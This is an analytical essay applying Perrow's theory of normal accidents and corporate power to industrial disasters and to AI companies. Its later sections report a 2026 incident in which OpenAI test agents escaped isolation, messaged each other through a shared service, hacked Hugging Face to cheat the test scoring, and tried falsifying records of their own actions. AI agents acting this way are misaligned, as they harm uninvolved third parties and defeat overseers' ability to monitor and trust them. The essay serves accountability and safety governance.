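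After the leak, OSHA inspected five of the plant's eighteen process units and alleged 221 violations. It proposed a penalty of $1,377,700, the largest in its history. Inspectors found that the company had required workers without respirators to sniff for leaks of phosgene, a deadly gas. But more than 90 percent of the proposed penalty was for poor record-keeping, including 128 injuries missing from the plant's log. The company eventually paid $408,500 to settle 556 alleged violations at two plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Union Carbide to Pay $408,500 Fine to Settle Health, Safety Violations* (1987). A fine of that size would hardly change the calculation in the invented example.

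### Fantasy documents

Companies and governments also have to persuade the public that they could cope with a disaster. The sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear meltdown, protecting Americans in an all-out nuclear war, and containing huge oil spills. Nobody had experience of such events, so the planners extrapolated from minor incidents and made unrealistic assumptions. Clarke called these plans "fantasy documents". Perrow, who wrote about them with Clarke, believed they helped organizations win approval from regulators, politicians and the public for systems that nobody could control.

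The idea is useful but easy to apply too broadly, because any plan for an unprecedented event has to rely on guesses, and preparation can work. Perrow acknowledged that widespread repairs seem to have prevented serious computer failures at the start of 2000. Engineers could test those repairs in advance, but nobody could rehearse evacuating Long Island under realistic conditions.

### Why he doubted regulators but still wanted them

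Perrow trusted government agencies only slightly more than companies. In *Why do regulatory organizations fail?*, Little lists Perrow's complaints about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors. It had too few staff for intensive inspections, its commissioners owed favors to politicians, and it depended too heavily on a few members of Congress. Perrow also considered it a case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. He thought Congress was the part of government most influenced by corporations and local interest groups, so it could not be relied on to correct these problems. Little points out that this explanation is about interests and influence, and that complexity and tight coupling play almost no part in it.

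He still wanted the government to control passive risks. Like companies, regulators have their own interests, but they do not earn the profits from a risky plant. His doubts about regulators also help explain why he preferred changes that need little supervision afterward, such as building smaller and more remote plants and no longer storing spent nuclear fuel in pools on top of reactors. An understaffed agency can check the size of a storage tank more easily than the quality of a company's management.

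### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program, launched in 1989, was a large test of self-regulation. Bhopal and other events had ruined the industry's reputation, and the share of the public with a favorable view of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The main American trade association required its members to adopt six codes with over 100 management practices. The codes required firms to reduce waste, for example, but set no amount. Firms graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

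In an early study, *Policing Pollution*, Cunningham (1994) found that the program suffered from collective action problems, which arise when each firm gains by leaving the effort to others. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, measured the program's results using federal reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. The program had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members owned about a third of the plants.

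The firms that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox suggest that some may have joined to hide their poor records, because membership made good and bad firms look alike. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But after 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and hardly changed among members.

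King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the program made members worse. When they controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start. The safer conclusion is that the program did not visibly reduce its members' emissions. The study measured routine pollution, so it tests Perrow's claim about accidents only indirectly.

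By 2002 the industry had replaced the program's old codes and added a security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs need impartial checks and a credible threat from government or campaign groups.

### Where self-policing has worked better

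American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Chemical companies also suffered for one another's failures, since most of the public did not distinguish between them, so a shared reputation cannot explain why INPO worked better. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, point out that INPO had fewer companies to deal with and that government regulation limited competition between them. INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It twice gave the commission its assessment of a member company, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

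INPO's record is evidence against distrusting all self-regulation, though it also supports Perrow's view that companies need outside pressure. It is harder to reconcile with his low opinion of the commission, because an agency with too few inspectors can still be effective if experts from other companies find the problems and can report them.

Perrow praised the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1975 and was receiving over 4,000 reports a year of incidents and near accidents. In 1974 a TWA flight had hit a mountain in Virginia because of a confusing map and a misread message from air traffic control. United Airlines had already warned its pilots about the hazard through an internal reporting program, which TWA lacked. An earlier national scheme had failed because pilots and controllers would not support it, even though the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them,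 promised not to punish those who reported. The new system succeeded after NASA took over supervision, an outside contractor ran it, and staff removed names from the reports. People who reported a mistake also received immunity in all but extreme cases. Perrow wanted similar systems for nuclear power and shipping.

Perrow described his hopes for safer nuclear plants to IEEE Spectrum. By 2001, he already thought the industry might in time make them highly reliable. But weeks after the Fukushima accident, he wrote in *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (2011) that nothing people build except nuclear bombs "has as much catastrophic potential as nuclear power plants". He did not deny that better management helps, but he thought it could not make the worst case acceptable.

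### Is power the right explanation?

Researchers including Karlene Roberts and Todd La Porte asked why some organizations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids, and called them high reliability organizations. In *High reliability organizations*, Little summarizes what these had in common: leaders who put safety first, constant training, backup systems, lessons from near misses, and authority for the people closest to a problem. If other industries could copy these practices, better management might achieve much of what Perrow thought required a change in who holds power.

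Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that lessons from air traffic control and aircraft carriers transfer to businesses such as chemical companies. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which makes the system loosely coupled. Safety is also its main purpose. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather, but a chemical company has to make and sell chemicals. Perrow complained that research on safer management rarely asks how important efficiency should be in a risky system, or who has the power to impose it.

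Sagan's study of the US nuclear weapons system also tested high reliability theory and found it inadequate. Group interests, production pressure and "macho" values had taken priority over safety. Since the military sells nothing, this finding shows that the profit motive is only one source of the problem. Perrow agreed that the cause was organizational and "not simply 'capitalism'".

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave more weight to culture in explaining the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber seals in its booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights, and NASA had gradually come to accept the damage as normal. The official report blamed production pressure, broken rules and a cover-up, but Vaughan concluded that the accident "resulted from mistake, not misconduct". NASA later came to accept falling foam in the same way before it lost the shuttle Columbia.

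Perrow objected that Vaughan's own evidence showed managers using their power. The night before the launch, engineers opposed it, and managers told them to take off their engineering hats and put on their managerial ones. "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power," he wrote. He had a point about that night, but an order from above does not explain why NASA had tolerated the erosion for years.

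The two accounts also overlap. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) traces the schedule pressure to a political bargain. NASA won approval for the shuttle by telling Congress that it would essentially pay for itself. She compares NASA with air traffic control, which stayed safe although it was also short of money and driven by deadlines. Pressure from above therefore does not make disaster inevitable. But the comparison cannot show how much culture matters, because the shuttle was experimental and airliners are standardized.

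Dulac and colleagues also call Perrow "unnecessarily pessimistic". They share his doubts about extra safety devices but say he overlooked other engineering solutions. Designers can use less hazardous materials, simplify the system or separate its parts. They can also limit the damage without foreseeing every cause, as shipbuilders do with lifeboats. This criticism is only partly fair, because Perrow himself recommended simpler and more loosely coupled designs, though he gave less attention to how much ordinary engineering can achieve. Dulac and colleagues accept that safer designs may be less efficient, and that engineers alone cannot decide how much efficiency to give up. A company that would pay for only a tenth of the damage from a disaster will usually give up too little.

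## How far does Perrow's argument apply to the incentives of AI companies?

Writers on AI use Perrow's theory of accidents more readily than his argument about power. Two papers that compare AI development with famous disasters cite him for limited purposes. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) credits him with the idea that complex, tightly coupled systems must sometimes fail, and draws on his work to describe how little the operators at Three Mile Island could see. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites him for the idea that failure is a normal possibility within a system, and for his point that organizations multiply the small probabilities of single failures and then ignore the tiny result.

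Kroll and colleagues agree with Perrow more than their citations suggest. They argue that people knew the hazards before disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal but failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. They reject the view that these were freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. Perrow said much the same about the same disasters. But Kroll and colleagues cite other writers when they discuss incentives, so a reader could easily mistake Perrow for a source of the view they reject.

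Neither paper uses Perrow's argument about profit and consent. Few if any other writers on AI do, and the closest parallels come from people who make the argument without citing him. In September 2026 a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the group accused the company of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". The Florida Department of Legal Affairs, in a complaint, accuses OpenAI of continuing dangerous conduct "for their own profit".

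Researchers have made similar points in calmer language. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists corporate indifference, meaning companies' acceptance of known risks when profits are at stake, among the things that make every AI risk worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats organizational failure and competition between developers as possible routes to catastrophe even without a hostile machine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that outsiders bear risks from AI that they have "little ability to scrutinize or contest", which is close to Perrow's complaint on behalf of bystanders.

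### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of their tasks were impossible. The agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to learn how OpenAI scored the test so they could cheat.

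The incident has some features of a normal accident. Agents working on separate tasks affected one another through a shared component, one of the sources of complexity Perrow listed. A safety measure also helped cause the accident, as at the Fermi reactor, since the tests were meant to show which safeguards the models needed.

The incident does not meet Perrow's strict definition, however. OpenAI had monitors that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight.

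Staff had also missed earlier signs. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant, and testing resumed within days. The warning from Davis-Besse had similarly stalled inside a company before Three Mile Island. So OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack, which raises Perrow's question of whether the people with power had reasons not to.

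### Production pressure

Barkett and colleagues argue that competition among a few AI companies, and between the United States and China, leads developers to treat safety work as an obstacle. Someone who wants to delay a release then has to prove it is dangerous, when the company should have to prove it is safe. They see the same reversal of the burden of proof at NASA before the Challenger launch.

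Part of Barkett and colleagues' evidence comes from people who left OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led the company's work on keeping AI systems under control, resigned in 2024, complaining that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo left the same year because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. People who resign over safety are not a typical sample of staff, and Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no "smoking gun". The departures and the companies' repeated changes to their safety policies could also come from organizations learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues propose testing this by looking at what prompts the policy changes, but leave the test to future research. Changes that follow new safety information would suggest learning, while changes that follow competitors' moves would suggest slipping standards.

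Their explanation draws more on Vaughan than on Perrow, since they describe well-meaning people who gradually accept warning signs as normal. Perrow's objection to Vaughan applies here too, because an account based on culture can leave out the person who sets the release schedule.

OpenAI does not blame deadlines for the Hugging Face incident, but its safety measures do require computing power and time. Its new controls add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, told a conference in August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security" (Forlini, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, 2026). His remark implies that speed and security compete for the same resources, which is a condition for production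 pressure, but it does not show how OpenAI had weighed them before the attack.

### Who investigated

OpenAI had a large stake in what the investigation found, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. When it first admitted responsibility on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said outside advisers were helping with its review, which its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing. It also invited two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behavior. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. Both reports appeared on August 26.

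| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July | June 26 to July 13, mostly the last week |
| What the agents did | Covered | Covered |
| How OpenAI handled the incident | Covered | Outside their scope |
| What OpenAI should change | Covered | Outside their scope |
| Control over publication | OpenAI's own | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The two reports differ in emphasis. OpenAI says that agents looking up solutions online were a main cause of the attack, though it also describes their efforts to get past the scoring. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents already had the answers, or could easily get them, and were trying to fool the scoring system. They also emphasized the agents' experiments with falsifying records of their own actions, which OpenAI's summary hardly discusses.

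The agents were the closest equivalent in this case to the operators Perrow thought investigators were too quick to blame, and they were what the outsiders could study. Only OpenAI reported on why its staff had missed the warnings. To its credit, it did not put all the blame on the models. OpenAI wrote in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its full technical report, as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, states more mildly that the signals "could have" done so.

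The outside investigation had other limits. The three researchers had so much material that they relied on an OpenAI model to analyze it, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They did report that they had noted any case in which OpenAI removed something important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they received. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI with inviting the researchers but object that the company chose them, decided what they saw and will decide what to do next. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

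### Who was harmed and who paid

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, so it was a bystander in Perrow's sense. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained login details for its internal messaging. By late July OpenAI had found that the agents had breached four other services, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said there could be more. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, but the company reported no effect on its products or its customers' data.

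OpenAI did spend substantial money and time, but it spent them on its own investigation and security. Experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation was worth between $4 million and $15 million, though some of it may have come out of the existing research budget. The company also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and to provide $100 million worth of computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build better defenses, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, but neither request was a legal claim.

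LASST's lawsuit seeks a court order that would stop OpenAI from causing such break-ins again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI calls the suit baseless. A California law signed in 2025 already prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own.

So far this is a mild case of the socialization of risk. The known victims were other technology businesses, and OpenAI could afford to compensate them if a court required it or the company decided it should. Perrow's argument would matter much more if AI agents shut down hospitals or banks, since the damage might then exceed what any AI company could pay.

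### Does self-restraint work?

AI companies have sometimes held back products to their own disadvantage. In April 2026 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but was less sure how much it helped in practice with finding them. That same month Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. The delay gave defenders a useful head start of about two months, but Anthropic decided who received the model first and how long their head start lasted.

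OpenAI's training pause raises the same difficulty, because a company that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up and so has a reason to keep its pauses short. Jackson and Ford thought the pause was sensible and criticized Anthropic, which had spoken in favor of pausing development, for not responding to it.

Companies have also published findings that embarrass them. Before a planned share sale, OpenAI described warnings it had missed. Anthropic searched its records after the Hugging Face incident and found three unrelated cases in which its models had done something similar. These disclosures compare well with Union Carbide's incomplete injury log. But it would have been difficult for OpenAI to stay silent, because Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Disclosure lets outsiders judge a company's choices and may shame the company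 into making better ones, but it doesn't force the company to do so.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on November 30, 2026, when they called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Such an agreement could ease production pressure, because everyone would slow down together. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within days that the proposed measure, how well a model predicts text, would be easy to game. As with Responsible Care, shared standards may achieve little without outside checks, and the proposal would restrain companies only if whoever did the checking had the power to penalize them.

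### Where the analogy is weak

One objection to applying Perrow's argument to AI companies is that their developers would share in a worldwide catastrophe, whereas the owner of a chemical plant can live far from it. This shared risk probably makes developers more careful, and Perrow himself thought flying was safe partly because elites fly. But developers also stand to gain far more than most people. Suppose a project had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Its founder might accept that risk for a fortune and a place in history, and could impose it on people who expected little benefit and would have refused. A founder who thinks rivals will build the same system anyway may also believe that stopping would not reduce the danger. And smaller accidents, such as the one at Hugging Face, can hurt outsiders while leaving the developers personally unharmed.

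Many people also choose to use AI and benefit from it, which makes them users in Perrow's scheme. Their consent means less if they don't know the risks, and Florida's complaint alleges that OpenAI knew of dangers in ChatGPT. More importantly, people who use a chatbot have not agreed to whatever its maker does in its laboratory. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

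The most important difference is that software is easier to change than a reactor. OpenAI could isolate the model responsible, stop its tests and redesign its systems within weeks, which no utility could have done with a nuclear plant. Part of the redesign was to separate its systems more thoroughly, the kind of looser coupling that Perrow recommended. But a company can't withdraw a system over a problem it hasn't noticed, and the agents broke into Hugging Face more than a week before OpenAI found out. A developer also can't recall a model after others have downloaded it. Perrow's advice to abandon the worst systems therefore fits AI as a whole poorly, though it may fit particular models or experiments that a company could not reverse.

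Barkett and colleagues write that AI companies are far more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage, and that many employ large safety teams. They argue that awareness does not help if the organization still rewards speed, but they admit that this claim is hard to verify.

### Preparing society or restraining companies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would direct more of the safety effort away from AI companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which they wrote with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI systems can do. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defense.

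Strengthening cyber defenses resembles Perrow's advice in *The Next Catastrophe* to reduce the damage a failure can do. It would also help against attackers who use freely available models, which restrictions on OpenAI cannot cover. But potential victims may have to do the work and pay for it themselves. LASST's complaint alludes to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organizations to make cyber defense an immediate priority. Stronger defenses are worth having regardless of who caused the danger, but Perrow's argument is relevant to who should pay for them.

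### Outside checks

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of the leading AI companies by independent experts with access to confidential information. The auditors would examine a company's products, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Their independence responds to Perrow's distrust of investigators with a stake in the outcome, and an audit this broad might have covered the tests that went wrong at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues also want to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and they recommend a separate body to supervise the auditors. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best practice in January 2026, while the top two, including the one that could rule out serious deception by the company, were not yet feasible. They also want governments to settle how insurance covers AI risks. Insurance could make companies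 pay for more of the harm they cause, provided that insurers inspect more carefully than Swiss Re did.

Barkett and colleagues' model for accident investigations is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of both the airlines and their regulator and publishes its findings in full. They also recommend anonymous reporting modeled on the aviation system that Perrow praised.

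The US Federal Trade Commission has used its existing powers to investigate AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. A subpoena takes away the company's control over what investigators see, which METR and Redwood had no power to do. But consumer law is better suited to protecting users than bystanders such as Hugging Face, and an inquiry into past conduct may come too late to prevent an accident.

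Production pressure is harder for outsiders to check, because it affects many small decisions inside a company. Barkett and colleagues recommend letting safety staff stop a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. OpenAI has introduced a narrower rule. When its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An auditor could check whether staff follow this rule when a major release is due.
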